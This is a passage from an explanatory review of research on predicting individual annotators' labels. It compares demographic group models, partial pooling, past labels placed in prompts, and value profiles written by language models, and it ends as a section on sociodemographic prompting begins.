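In these tests, the system predicted ratings for members of the target group who had rated the comment. A new comment has no raters, so a builder would have to decide which profiles to put into the model. Describing one typical member would again give the group a single opinion. Drawing many real annotators at random, as Jury Learning does, would avoid this.

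### Choosing parts of the network by annotator

In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) argue that a single network can fit the largest groups best. Their model, DEM-MoE, has several small sub-networks, called experts, and uses only two or three for each prediction.

The input x again joins a text vector, an annotator vector and demographic vectors. A layer called the gate turns x into a probability for each expert:

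p = softmax(Wx + b)

The model keeps the experts with the highest probabilities and adds up their outputs, fⱼ(x), weighted by those probabilities:

h = Σⱼ pⱼ fⱼ(x), over the chosen experts

A final layer converts h into a rating. People with similar attributes will tend to use the same experts, which lets an expert learn from all of them without having to fit everyone else. Nobody assigns experts to groups in advance. The gate also receives the text and the annotator's own vector, so two people with identical attributes can still use different experts.

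Training minimizes the squared error plus several penalties. Some keep the model from sending everything to one expert and encourage the experts to produce different outputs. Another is meant to make groups within an attribute, such as men and women, use different experts.

Xu and colleagues tested DEM-MoE on five datasets. Four already existed: Kumar and colleagues' toxicity ratings, the chatbot safety ratings from DICES, and the offensiveness and politeness ratings from POPQUORN, which they treated as separate datasets. For the fifth, which was new, annotators read excerpts from conversations between doctors and men with prostate cancer, imagined themselves as the patient, and rated how well the doctor communicated.

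The researchers compared DEM-MoE with five other models, including Jury Learning, Deng and colleagues' annotator vectors, a text-only model, and a Llama language model fine-tuned with annotators' attributes in its prompt. For each attribute, they measured the average error in predicting individual ratings across the attribute's groups.

| Dataset | Annotators | Agreement (1 is perfect) | DEM-MoE compared with the best other model |
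|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 17,172 | 0.27 | More accurate on all six attributes, including race, age and politics |
| Offensiveness | 262 | 0.29 | More accurate for gender, age, occupation and education, but not race |
| Doctors' communication | 589 | 0.29 | More accurate on every attribute except gender, where it tied |
| Politeness | 506 | 0.44 | Tied for gender and education |
| Chatbot safety | 123 | 0.24 | Less accurate than the fine-tuned Llama model |

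The toxicity result is the strongest, because only about 40% of annotators appeared in both the training and test data, compared with 85% to 92% on the other datasets. DEM-MoE gives every new annotator the same default vector, so its predictions for these people can differ only with their demographic vectors and the text. The advantage was smaller when Xu and colleagues averaged the predictions for each comment, with DEM-MoE performing about as well as the leading alternatives on toxicity and politeness.

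Jury Learning did much worse than DEM-MoE on the toxicity data, although Gordon and colleagues had developed Jury Learning on the same ratings. This may be partly because a large share of the annotators were new, and most of Jury Learning's original improvement came from vectors for individual annotators.

Xu and colleagues suggest that DEM-MoE works best when annotators often disagree, when demographics predict their ratings, and when the data include many ratings for each combination of attributes. Tahaei and Bergler (2025) similarly found, in *Demographic Features for Annotation-Aware Classification*, that conditioning a model's predictions on annotators' demographics improved the classification of sexist posts most where annotators disagreed. This is to be expected, because when everyone gives a post the same label, there are no differences for annotators' attributes to explain.

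The five datasets fit the other parts of this explanation less well. The safety data have the lowest agreement and about 900 ratings per combination of attributes, far more than any other dataset, yet DEM-MoE did not come first there. The model did well on the data on doctors, which have only about 16 ratings per combination. Weak demographic differences in the safety ratings could explain the safety result. But race strongly predicted politeness ratings, and the model had little success with those. Five datasets are too few to separate these factors.

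It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the experts. DEM-MoE has about five times as many trainable parameters as Jury Learning, its closest competitor. Xu and colleagues point out that several models that performed worse were even larger, so size alone can't explain the results. But DEM-MoE also differs from Jury Learning in how it learns its vectors and in its training penalties. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that they may have missed better settings for the other models.

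On politeness, the experts used differed most between racial groups, which fits the finding that race best predicted those ratings. But training encouraged groups to use different experts, which weakens this evidence. Not every expert represented a recognizable group. On toxicity, for example, one specialized in Black annotators, conservatives and people with master's degrees.

### Borrowing from similar people

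All these models have to predict ratings for people they have little data on. Statisticians describe the options as degrees of pooling. A model with no pooling learns about each annotator only from that person's own labels, while one with complete pooling treats everyone alike. With partial pooling, predictions for someone with many labels rely mostly on those labels, and predictions for someone with few labels rely mostly on data from similar people. Xu and Jurgens find that most annotator models, including the most successful ones, use some form of partial pooling.

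The simplest version estimates how strict an annotator is compared with everyone else:

estimate = w × (annotator's own average) + (1 − w) × (group's average), where w = n / (n + σ²/τ²)

Here n is the number of texts the annotator has labelled, σ² is the random variance in a single rating, and τ² is the variance from stable differences between members of the group. If τ² is a tenth of the total variance, σ²/τ² is 9. The annotator's own average then gets a weight of 10% after one rating, 50% after nine, and 69% after 20.

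The same reasoning applies to groups, whose averages a model can pull towards the average of all annotators. Suppose groups typically differ from the overall average by 0.14 points (a variance of 0.02), every annotator has rated 20 comments, and individuals vary as before, with a total variance of 1. A model that ignored groups altogether would typically be off by 0.14 points. The other two approaches depend on the size of the group:

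| Annotators in the group | Typical error using only the group's own average | Typical error with partial pooling | Average estimate for a group that is really 0.5 points stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.44 |

When a group has only two annotators, using its average gives a larger error than ignoring the group, because the average mostly reflects who those two people happen to be. Partial pooling halves that error and does slightly better than ignoring the group. With 50 annotators, partial pooling is barely more accurate than the group's average.

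The last column shows that a group of two that is really half a point stricter than everyone else appears only 0.11 points stricter. For this group, partial pooling gives a worse estimate on average than using its own ratings alone. The method reduces the typical error across many small groups, but it relies on the assumption that none of them is very unusual, so it most misrepresents small groups with distinctive views.

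Neural networks don't usually calculate these weights, but they borrow information in similar ways. DEM-MoE applies a penalty much like AART's to group vectors as well as annotator vectors. In Jury Learning, all annotators share one network, and each group's vector is trained on labels from all its members. Gordon and colleagues warn that such a system can borrow too much and erase the views of unusual individuals or of people who belong to several groups.

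Their results by race are somewhat reassuring, because error was lowest for Hispanic annotators, the smallest of the four racial groups. But that group still had 424 people, which is large by the standards of the table. The toxicity dataset contains more than 2,500 combinations of attributes, with about seven annotators for each. A model therefore has to predict the ratings of, for example, older Black conservative women mostly from people who share only some of those attributes. If these women's views differ from what each attribute suggests separately, there may be too little data to learn this. DEM-MoE does not explicitly represent such combinations. Zhang and Coltekin argue in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* that finer-grained attributes explain people's perspectives better, but finer categories also leave fewer annotators in each one.

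Xu and Jurgens warn that pooling by demographic group can also reinforce the boundaries between groups and hide variation within them. Average error may not reveal that variation, because an annotator can agree with their group on most texts and differ sharply on a few.

C is such a person. If C has rated 20 posts and only two were in dialect, the same formula gives C's own ratings a weight of 18% when estimating how C judges dialect. The other 82% comes from whoever the model treats as similar to C. Other dialect speakers would be a good source. But if the dataset records age, gender and education and not dialect, most of the estimate could come from people who find those posts offensive.

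## Does knowing an annotator's demographics help to predict their labels?

Using similar people's labels to predict an annotator's works only if people who share an attribute also judge texts alike. Assuming that they do just because group averages differ is the ecological fallacy. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example that white annotators may be more likely on average to label African American English as toxic, but that doesn't mean every white annotator is.

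### Group averages and individual guesses

Suppose 20 people from each of two groups rate the same comment from 1 to 5:

| | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 | Rated 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 3.0 |
| Group B | 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 2.7 |

The gap of 0.3 points is about as large as the differences by race and age that Pei and Jurgens found. But 18 of the 20 ratings in group A have an exact match in group B. A random member of group A gives a higher rating than a random member of group B 46% of the time, and a lower one 31% of the time.

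Knowing an annotator's group barely helps a model predict that person's rating. Predicting the overall average of 2.85 for everyone gives a root-mean-square error of 1.13 points, and predicting each group's own average gives 1.12. If predictions must be whole numbers, predicting 3 for everyone is right for 12 of the 40 people, and no pair of separate predictions for the two groups is right for more.

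### How much variation demographics explain

In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) measured how much of the variation in labels is explained by persona variables, the facts a dataset records about its annotators. These include demographics in every dataset, and attitudes or habits such as media use in some. Hu and Collier fitted a regression to each of ten datasets, with a separate average rating for each text. For comparison, they ran a similar regression on an American election survey. The table shows some of the results.

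| What people judged | Persona variables | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness (POPQUORN) | Demographics | 1.4% |
| Offensiveness (POPQUORN) | Demographics | 2.9% |
| Sentiment | Demographics, attitudes | 3.6% |
| Irony | Demographics | 9.1% |
| Toxicity (Kumar and colleagues' ratings) | Demographics, attitudes, habits | 10.6% |
| Choice of president in 2012 | Demographics, attitudes, habits | 71.9% |

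The election result shows that the method can find a strong link where one exists. In the ten labelling tasks, persona variables explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance, and the highest figure includes attitudes as well as demographics. The text and persona variables together left between 25% and 70% of the variance unexplained. The regression only adds up separate effects, so a model that learns how attributes combine could explain somewhat more.

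In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked only at differences in how people judged the same text. No single demographic attribute explained more than 1.7% of this variation in the DICES safety ratings, 2.6% in POPQUORN, or 6.2% in D3CODE, whose annotators came from 21 countries. Two annotators from the same demographic group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups.

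Even some of these small differences may come from a few unusual individuals. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed the POPQUORN offensiveness ratings with a separate baseline for each annotator, which Pei and Jurgens had left out. With these baselines included, no annotator characteristic had a clear effect by itself, and they found the same in a dataset of hate speech ratings. However, their method shrinks small and uncertain effects towards zero, so it could have hidden modest group differences.

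They did find some effects that depended on the text or on two attributes together. Hateful words raised older annotators' offensiveness ratings more than younger annotators'. In the hate speech data, among strong conservatives, older people gave lower ratings than younger people, but among strong liberals they gave higher ratings, a reversal that an average for all older people would hide.

But such combinations can easily appear by chance. Hindu annotators appeared to find texts full of slang and misspellings less hateful. Maurer and colleagues traced this to chance, because more Hindu annotators happened to receive such texts, which they tended to rate as not hateful. A model trained on the data could learn this coincidence as a general pattern among Hindu annotators. When the researchers split D3CODE's annotators into two random halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both.

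### Real groups against shuffled groups

Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether a model could still use group differences. They took 111,780 of Kumar and colleagues' toxicity ratings, from 5,002 annotators, and converted them to "toxic" or "not toxic". Their baseline was the design with a shared encoder and a separate output layer for each annotator. They then added a layer for each demographic group between the encoder and the annotators' own layers. In the gender model, for example, the encoder's output passes through a layer shared by all women before it reaches each woman's own layer. They tested gender, age, education and sexual orientation one at a time.

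Each group layer adds 590,592 parameters, which might improve predictions however the annotators are grouped. The researchers therefore trained a third version in which they randomly shuffled annotators between groups, keeping each group's size the same. If real attributes carry useful information, the model should predict better with real groups than with shuffled ones. The scores below are F1 scores averaged over the two labels.

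| Annotators | No groups | Real groups | Shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Non-binary people | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Aged 65 or older | 63.3 | 64.7 | 62.8 |
| Below high school education | 58.3 | 62.1 | 60.2 |

None of the differences was significant. The largest gaps in the table are for very small groups, such as the 25 people without a high school education, whose scores varied by several points between runs. For most groups, the shuffled version had the highest average.

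This comparison measures how much knowing an annotator's group improves predictions when the model already has about 17 labels from each person. The improvement could be very small even if group differences are real. In the earlier example of partial pooling, knowing a new annotator's group removes 2% of the variance in a single rating, about as much as knowing one or two of their own ratings would. Once a model has made good use of 17 ratings, knowing the group removes only another 0.2%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that demographics add little to a person's own labels, but it can't show whether they help when the model has no labels from that person.

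### Known annotators and new annotators

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested both cases. They built a collection called DEMO from five existing datasets, which cover the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of comments, the politeness of emails, the safety of chatbot conversations, and sentiment. It has 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators, with age, gender, race and education recorded in a common format. (Occhipinti and colleagues later used three of the five tasks to study models that receive attributes in a prompt, without training.)

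The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to predict each annotator's label. The input was the text alone, or the text with the annotator's attributes, an ID, or both. One test used new texts labelled by annotators who appeared in the training data, and the other used new annotators. They trained each version 30 times.

| Added to the text | Known annotators | New annotators |
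|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Better than text alone | Almost no gain |
| ID | Much better than text alone | Almost no gain |
| Attributes and ID | About the same as ID alone | Almost no gain |

Attributes helped only with known annotators, so their benefit probably did not come from general patterns in how demographic groups rate texts. Unlike an ID, such patterns could also help with new annotators. For example, if a new annotator is a woman in her forties with a college degree, a model could use what it learned from similar women in the training data.

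To find out where the improvement came from, Orlikowski and colleagues compared annotators who had a unique combination of attributes with those who had a common one. In the intimacy data, 16 of the 261 annotators were white women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree. Only one was a Black man aged 35 to 39 with a high school education or less, so his four attributes identify him as precisely as an ID would. Adding attributes improved predictions mainly for annotators with unique combinations and brought no consistent gain for those with common ones. The model had apparently learned how particular annotators label and used their attributes to identify them.

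The researchers also suggest that people with rare combinations of attributes may have had experiences that affect their judgments more strongly. Shuffling the profiles could separate the two explanations. If a model did just as well when each person received somebody else's equally rare profile, it would be using the profile only as an ID. The failure with new annotators already favours the ID explanation but doesn't prove it, because few new annotators would closely resemble someone with a rare profile.

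The evidence about new annotators is stronger for some tasks than for others. For offensiveness, the model learned from only 183 people and made predictions for 53, which is too few to learn much about small groups. For sentiment, it learned from 1,036 people and made predictions for 297, and attributes still gave almost no gain. However, all the profiles listed for that dataset are of people aged 50 or over, which leaves less room for age to matter. A real but small group effect could also fail to show up in these scores. The experiment does show that four common attributes gave no useful improvement for new people on any of five tasks.

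People's earlier writing can identify them as well as show what they think. Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, predicted Reddit users' verdicts on whether the author of a post had behaved badly. Their model got 71.4% of verdicts right when given five of a user's past comments on similar situations, compared with 67.1% when given five random comments. Choosing only from comments that disclosed demographics, or any other particular kind of personal information, did not work better than choosing from all of the user's comments. These scores are modest, since about 70% of all verdicts were that the author had done nothing wrong.

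### Why other studies found a benefit

Fleisig and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since demographics improved their model's predictions and IDs made them worse. But their ratings came without annotator IDs, so they created one for each distinct set of answers to the demographic and survey questions. Each ID therefore carried the same information as the annotator's full profile, but as an arbitrary code.

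The comparison therefore doesn't show that groups predict ratings better than individuals do. RoBERTa, the language model they used, is about 65 times smaller than Llama 3 and had fewer than 20 training labels for a typical annotator. In DEMO, Llama 3 had about 30 to 35 such labels on four of the tasks and more than 200 on the fifth. These differences could explain why Llama 3 learned from written IDs and RoBERTa did not.

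Some evidence also suggests that full profiles helped partly by identifying individual annotators, most of whom also appeared in the training data. Hu and Collier found that persona variables explained 10.6% of the variance in the same dataset. That is about 14% of the variance left once the text is known, and would reduce the typical error by about 7%. Fleisig and colleagues reduced their model's error by 22% with full profiles. They measured error differently, and their model could learn combinations of variables that Hu and Collier's regression left out, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the model used some profiles to identify individuals. The 10% reduction from demographics alone is harder to explain this way, because more people share the same demographics than share a full profile.

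Jury Learning never tested individual vectors without group vectors, so its results don't conflict with the finding that knowing annotators' groups adds little once a model can identify each annotator.

Zhang and Coltekin challenge the 2023 experiment more directly. They blame its null result on the separate output layers, which had too few labels per person to learn from, and on testing one attribute at a time. Their own model uses the full combination of attributes and a training penalty similar to AART's. It achieved F1 scores of 0.645 on Kumar and colleagues' toxicity ratings and 0.725 on a hate speech dataset, compared with 0.543 and 0.608 for separate output layers.

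Their criticism of the output layers is reasonable. A group layer can affect a prediction only through the annotator's own layer, and if that layer has learned little from 17 labels, useful group information may be lost. But for the same reason, separate layers are a poor measure of what a model can learn about individuals. A learned vector for each annotator would have been a fairer comparison, because it works better with few labels. Nearly all the annotators in the hate speech test, and about two thirds of those in the toxicity test, also appeared in the training data. A more detailed combination of attributes describes a person's background more fully, but it also identifies the person more exactly, and the two effects are hard to separate without a shuffled control.

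The size of the benefit also depends on which language model encodes the text. The table gives F1 for a text-only model trained on majority labels and for Zhang and Coltekin's model with attributes.

| Text encoder | Hate speech: text alone | Hate speech: attributes added | Toxicity: text alone | Toxicity: attributes added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 0.415 | 0.725 | 0.486 | 0.645 |
| BERT | 0.698 | 0.708 | 0.593 | 0.629 |
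| RoBERTa | 0.702 | 0.710 | 0.613 | 0.645 |

The main results use Sentence-BERT, an encoder with which the text-only model did unusually badly. With the other two encoders, attributes added 0.03 to 0.04 on toxicity but only about 0.01 on hate speech, which is less than the variation between runs.

Much of the conflict between findings therefore comes from using different baselines. Demographic attributes often improve predictions over using the text alone, especially when the annotators also appear in the training data and the model can use their profiles to identify them. There is little evidence that attributes improve on a good representation of the individual annotator.

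The choice of data probably explains some of the remaining differences between results. Fleisig, Gordon, and Zhang and Coltekin all used the toxicity ratings, where persona variables explained more variance than in any other dataset that Hu and Collier examined. DEM-MoE also did best on these ratings, even with mostly new annotators, so demographics may well help a little in predicting how new annotators rate toxicity. There was much less to learn from the offensiveness, politeness and sentiment ratings in DEMO.

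### Predicting a group's average

Demographics should be more useful for predicting how a group will respond on average. The average of n people's labels contains less random variation than a single label, and Wang and colleagues express this as:

expected squared error = squared error in predicting the true average + σ²/n

Here σ² is the variance between individuals that their attributes can't explain. In the two-group example, predicting with the group's average instead of the overall average lowers the expected squared error for one person by less than 2%. For the average of 20 new people from the same group, it lowers the error by 26%, from 0.085 to 0.063. The group difference is the same size in both cases, but averaging over 20 people reduces the individual variation.

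Wang and colleagues tested whether demographics help by training four Llama and Qwen language models on each of the datasets DICES, D3CODE and POPQUORN. The models predicted whether each annotator would call a text offensive. One version received only the text, another also received the annotator's attributes, and a third had to reason, before answering, about how those attributes might affect the judgment.

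| What the models predicted | Text alone | Attributes | Attributes with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual labels (F1, higher is better) | 0.357 | 0.355 | 0.351 |
| Share of a group saying "offensive" (squared error, lower is better) | 0.198 | 0.179 | 0.181 |
| Share of all annotators saying "offensive" (squared error, lower is better) | 0.120 | 0.095 | 0.075 |

Demographic attributes did not improve predictions for individual annotators, but they reduced the error for groups and reduced it more for the whole pool. Wang and colleagues conclude that tests on individual labels underestimate the value of demographics.

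The result for the whole pool is weak evidence for this, because differences between groups largely cancel out when everyone is averaged together. A simpler explanation is that a model given only the text tends to predict the same yes-or-no answer for every annotator, even when they disagree. Adding profiles makes the predicted answers vary. This moves the predicted share of yes answers closer to the real share even if the model changes its answer for the wrong people, so shuffling the profiles among annotators might have worked just as well.

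Another result in the same paper supports this explanation. When the models saw only the text and directly estimated what share of people would find it offensive, their error was 0.045, compared with 0.075 when the yes-or-no answers from the best demographic version were averaged. A builder who wants the overall split would do better to have the model predict it directly than to simulate annotators one by one.

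A more specific test is whether the models learned how groups differ. The version with reasoning was better than the others at predicting which groups tend to call texts offensive more or less often. But when a group's response to a particular text departed from its usual tendency, the trained models did not predict the direction of the departure significantly better than chance. To predict C's labels, a model would need to learn which texts C judges differently, because C agrees with other annotators except on posts in dialect.

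## What describes an annotator better than demographics?

An annotator's earlier labels are the most direct evidence of which texts that person judges differently from others. A builder can put those labels in a language model's prompt, use them to group annotators who agree, or have a language model summarize them as a list of values. Other descriptions come from attitude questionnaires and from what annotators have written about themselves.

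### Past labels in the prompt

Opt-ICL, the system that won LeWiDi 2025, relies on a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. The prompt contains the task, the annotator's demographics, as many of the annotator's labelled texts as fit into 3,000 tokens (the word pieces a language model reads), and finally the new text (Sorensen and Choi, 2025, *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*). The model then gives a probability for each possible label. Sorensen and Choi first fine-tuned the model on prompts of this kind, each containing one annotator's labels, so that it would learn to use the examples.

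They then removed parts of the system to see which mattered. The table shows the error on individual labels (lower is better). The full prompts included 16 past labels on average for irony and 29 to 35 for the other tasks.

| Task | Always the most common label | One past label, with demographics | Many past labels, no demographics | Many past labels, with demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 0.316 | 0.305 | 0.295 | 0.289 |
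| Sarcasm | 0.239 | 0.185 | 0.156 | 0.156 |
| Paraphrase | 0.362 | 0.216 | 0.122 | 0.119 |
| Natural language inference | 0.345 | 0.321 | 0.268 | 0.270 |

Removing demographics made a significant difference only on irony, where the effect was small, but the competition's data included few demographic variables. Cutting the labels in the prompt to one raised the error on every task. The error nearly doubled on paraphrases, even though the prompt also contained an annotator ID and only four people had labelled the paraphrases. Labels in the prompt helped the model much more than anything it had learned about that ID in training.

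Past labels were not enough to predict irony without fine-tuning on the irony data. The error was 0.316, the same as always predicting the most common label. The method is also slow, taking over 23 hours on one processor to predict about 18,700 irony labels.

Each irony annotator had about 120 labels in the training data, far more than fit in the prompt, so a builder has to choose which to include. Sorensen and Choi chose at random. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, compared two other ways of choosing ten labels for models they did not fine-tune. One keeps the annotator's usual mix of answers. The other picks texts that are similar to the new one but not near copies of each other. It scores each candidate as 0.7 times its similarity to the new text minus 0.3 times its similarity to the closest text already chosen.

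With GPT-4o, the two methods did about equally well. Similar texts gave an error of 0.294 on irony, against 0.300 for the usual mix, but did slightly worse on sarcasm. Claude Haiku 3.5 and Llama 3.1 got 37% to 40% of the irony labels wrong, while always predicting the most common label got 32% wrong. Ignatev and colleagues blame these models' weak support for some of the nine languages. Lack of fine-tuning may also have contributed, because Opt-ICL's underlying model also did worse than the baseline on irony before it was fine-tuned.

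The choice of examples could matter more for someone like C. If C has rated 20 posts, two of them in dialect, a random choice of ten leaves out both dialect posts 24% of the time. A search for similar texts would probably find them when the new post is also in dialect, because such searches depend heavily on vocabulary.

Ignatev and colleagues inspected the predictions and found that the models reproduced annotators' habits well. One paraphrase annotator used the rating 0 much more than the others, and the models' predictions matched this. The models never predicted 0 for two annotators who rarely used it. They were worse at predicting disagreement about particular texts. For many texts that look straightforward, they tended to predict that everyone would agree. In one of these, a post recalls when people could live for a day on small coins, and the reply is "How old are you?" Most annotators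 found the reply ironic.

### Past labels from new annotators

LeWiDi 2025 tested only annotators who also appeared in the training data. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, tested new ones. They fine-tuned a Gemma 2 model on half of the annotators in each dataset, then gave it some labels from each remaining annotator and had it predict that annotator's other labels. The table shows the percentage of these labels it predicted correctly.

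| Information about the new rater | Political opinions | Toxicity | Chatbot safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0 | 70.5 | 71.8 |
| All recorded attributes | 61.0 | 70.7 | 71.6 |
| One past label | 53.9 | 71.6 | 72.9 |
| Up to 4 past labels | 58.0 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Up to 16 past labels | 61.4 | 75.5 | 77.0 |

On toxicity and chatbot safety, one past label from an annotator was more useful than all the recorded attributes combined, including demographics and survey answers. The toxicity ratings come from Kumar and colleagues' dataset. The attributes gave only a tiny gain for new raters. Fleisig and colleagues' model did much better with similar information, and the tiny gain here fits the suspicion that their model used full profiles partly to recognize individuals. However, the Gemma model had only about 430 toxicity raters to learn from, which is few for 18 attributes.

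Attributes did much better on political opinions, where the model needed about 16 past answers to match them. The attributes included each person's party and political ideology, which are closely related to the questions.

### What people have written about themselves

Henderson and colleagues, who predicted Reddit users' verdicts on other people's conflicts, also tested which kinds of personal information were useful. They used search patterns to find past comments that disclosed demographics, experiences, attitudes or relationships. Phrases such as "I think" marked an attitude, for example. The model then received up to five comments of one kind, chosen for their similarity to the new post. Because one verdict was much more common than the other, F1 averaged over the two is more informative than accuracy:

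| Past comments given to the model | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 56.0 |
| Relationships | 56.0 |
| Experiences | 56.1 |
| Attitudes | 57.4 |
| Demographics | 58.6 |
| Five most similar comments of any kind | 62.6 |

Demographic disclosures did best of the four kinds, but this category was unusually broad, so the result may not count against looking beyond demographics. The category covered any statement of identity, including one user's remark about being an omnivore who cooks vegan food, and the model received such statements more often than statements of age or gender. The model also received whole comments, which can contain much more than the disclosure.

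Relevance to the new post mattered more than disclosure. About three quarters of the five most similar comments contained none of the four kinds of disclosure. Using five random comments gave almost the same accuracy as using none. Similar comments from the same forum may well include the user's verdicts on similar disputes, and if so, they work much like past labels.

Most annotation projects have no such record to search. Each user in this dataset had written at least 20 other comments in the forum. The main experiments tested the method on new posts rather than new people, and it could only help with a new person who had a similar comment history.

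### Groups of annotators who agree

A builder who has only labels and annotator IDs can still group annotators by how much they agree. *Beyond Majority Voting* calculates kappa for each pair of annotators on the texts that both labelled, and treats 1 − kappa as the distance between them. A standard clustering algorithm then groups annotators who are close together. Each group's majority answer becomes one label, and the model has an output layer for each group. For example, 11 annotators who labelled sentiment in a set of Nigerian Pidgin posts formed groups of three, three and five.

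On 15 datasets with enough annotators to group, models with one layer per group beat models with one layer per annotator on 11 and lost on four. Three sentiment datasets account for over four fifths of the net gain in F1. The comparisons with majority vote are also uneven. On posts in Mozambican Portuguese, the majority-vote model scored 26.5, the score a model would get by labelling every post neutral. Its training had probably failed, so beating it is weak evidence that grouping annotators helps.

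All these scores measure how well the combined predictions match the majority label, so they can't show whether a group describes its members well. C agrees with most people about insults and harmless posts, so C would probably join a group that outvotes C on every post in dialect. A new annotator could join a group only after labelling some of the same texts as existing annotators, and the experiments did not include this case.

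### Stated attitudes

Unlike past labels, a questionnaire can describe someone who has never labelled anything. Its usefulness depends on how closely the questions match the task. In the political survey, knowing only a new person's ideology raised accuracy from 52.0% to 59.2%, while knowing only their race raised it to 52.5%, and education or sex alone raised it to 52.1%. Much of the gain from ideology is unsurprising, since someone's stated ideology nearly summarizes the opinions the model had to predict.

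Asking new raters whether they considered toxic comments a problem raised accuracy on toxicity by only 0.2 percentage points. Sap and colleagues found a much stronger link between racist beliefs and ratings of anti-Black posts, but they asked several questions about the subject of the posts and compared average ratings instead of single labels. Answers to a general question about toxicity may do little to predict how someone will judge a particular joke or insult. A project that covers many subjects might need a long, intrusive questionnaire to do better.

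### From labels to a value profile

Sorensen and colleagues tried to get a similar description without a questionnaire. One language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reads some of a person's labels and writes a value profile, a short list of values and beliefs that might explain them. A second model, a fine-tuned Gemma 2, uses the profile to predict how the person would label a new text.

Suppose C has labelled four posts:

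| Post | C's label |
|---|---|
| A friendly greeting in African American English | not offensive |
| A complaint about traffic, with swearwords | not offensive |
| An insult about a stranger's weight | offensive |
| A demand that immigrants leave the country | offensive |

The first model might write: "Attacks on people are offensive. Informal language and swearing are acceptable. Friendly intent matters more than wording." The second model then reads this profile and a new post in which C's friend teases another friend in dialect. Suppose it gives "not offensive" a probability of 0.3 without the profile and 0.8 with it. If C labels the post "not offensive", the cross-entropy falls from 1.20 to 0.22. Sorensen and colleagues averaged such changes over all the predicted labels to measure how much useful information a profile contains.

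Real profiles help much less on average. On toxicity, they lowered the cross-entropy for new raters from 0.569 to 0.509. That is 76% of the improvement from giving the model up to 32 past labels directly. The share was 74% for political opinions and 71% for chatbot safety. A profile therefore loses some information, but people can read and edit it.

Changing the profile can reverse a prediction. In one test, the model judged a new text, "Choosing not to get a vaccine." It gave "immoral" a probability of 94% when the profile put the collective good above individual needs, and "moral" a probability of 92% when the profile stressed individual liberty. Each "rater" in the dataset behind these profiles is a single value, right or duty instead of a person, so real people's profiles will usually be less clear-cut.

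The method works for new people, but only after they have labelled at least two texts. How well it works also depends on which model writes the profiles. On chatbot safety, predictions were worse with profiles written by two smaller Gemma models than with no profile.

### Stereotypes without demographics

Sorensen and colleagues present value profiles as a way to reduce the false generalizations that come from grouping people by demographics. Using a profile avoids the assumption that an annotator thinks like other people of the same age or race, but the model that writes the profile may draw on stereotypes about which beliefs go together. Its instructions include the sentence "It is okay to be speculative as long as you are exhaustive."

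The published profiles contain plenty of speculation. One rater had apparently judged only two actions, providing homes for homeless people and ending homelessness, and called both moral. That rater's profile lists 12 beliefs, including a positive view of government intervention and possibly a religious or philosophical commitment to charity. Another profile, which one of the smaller models wrote from toxicity labels, says its subject believes in traditional gender roles and "is susceptible to conspiracy theories". Finding a comment inoffensive is very weak evidence for either trait. The subject of such a caricature might find it more insulting than a demographic label.

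Good predictions don't show that the details are true. Sorensen and colleagues also selected small sets of profiles for many raters to share and assigned each new rater the profile that best fitted their past labels. The table compares the percentage of labels predicted correctly.

| Profile | Political opinions | Toxicity | Chatbot safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rater's own | 60.3 | 74.8 | 75.7 |
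| Best of two shared profiles | 59.3 | 70.1 | 75.6 |
| Best of eight shared profiles | 60.8 | 73.1 | 76.9 |

On chatbot safety, assigning each rater one of two shared profiles worked as well as writing a separate profile for each rater. The two shared profiles differ mainly in how strongly the rater reacts to offensive language, so most of the useful information was about strictness, and the more personal claims in individual profiles added little. On toxicity, individual profiles worked better than even a set of eight shared ones.

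False details in a profile could still affect predictions. When another language model was given two profiles and two sets of predictions, it matched them correctly 80% to 96% of the time. Sorensen and colleagues chose pairs with very different predictions, which made matching easier, but the test still shows that predictions follow a profile's wording in ways a reader would expect. If a profile wrongly attributes traditional views on gender to someone, the model may apply those views to the next post about women. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people correct their profiles or write their own, and they list a study of how well represented people feel as future work. Asking raters which lines of their profiles describe them would also test accuracy directly.

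Groups formed without demographic data can also follow social divisions. In the political survey, one group that shared a profile consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives, and another mostly of liberals, although the method had no data on ideology. But on chatbot safety, four such groups had almost the same mix of gender, race, age, education and country. A builder can't know in advance whether the groups will follow social divisions, and checking requires the demographic data that the method was meant to do without. The datasets in *Beyond Majority Voting* identify annotators only by anonymous codes, so they don't show whether the three groups of Nigerian Pidgin annotators differ in age, religion or region.

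## Does a language model asked to answer as a group give that group's judgments?

Sociodemographic prompting needs no annotators, whereas the methods described so far all learn from labels that annotators have given. The user tells a language model to answer as a person with certain attributes, or asks it how such people would answer, and relies on what the model learned about them in training. For example, a platform could ask a model how Black women would judge a comment and get an answer in seconds, without consulting any Black women.

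### Reading a group's ratings from a model

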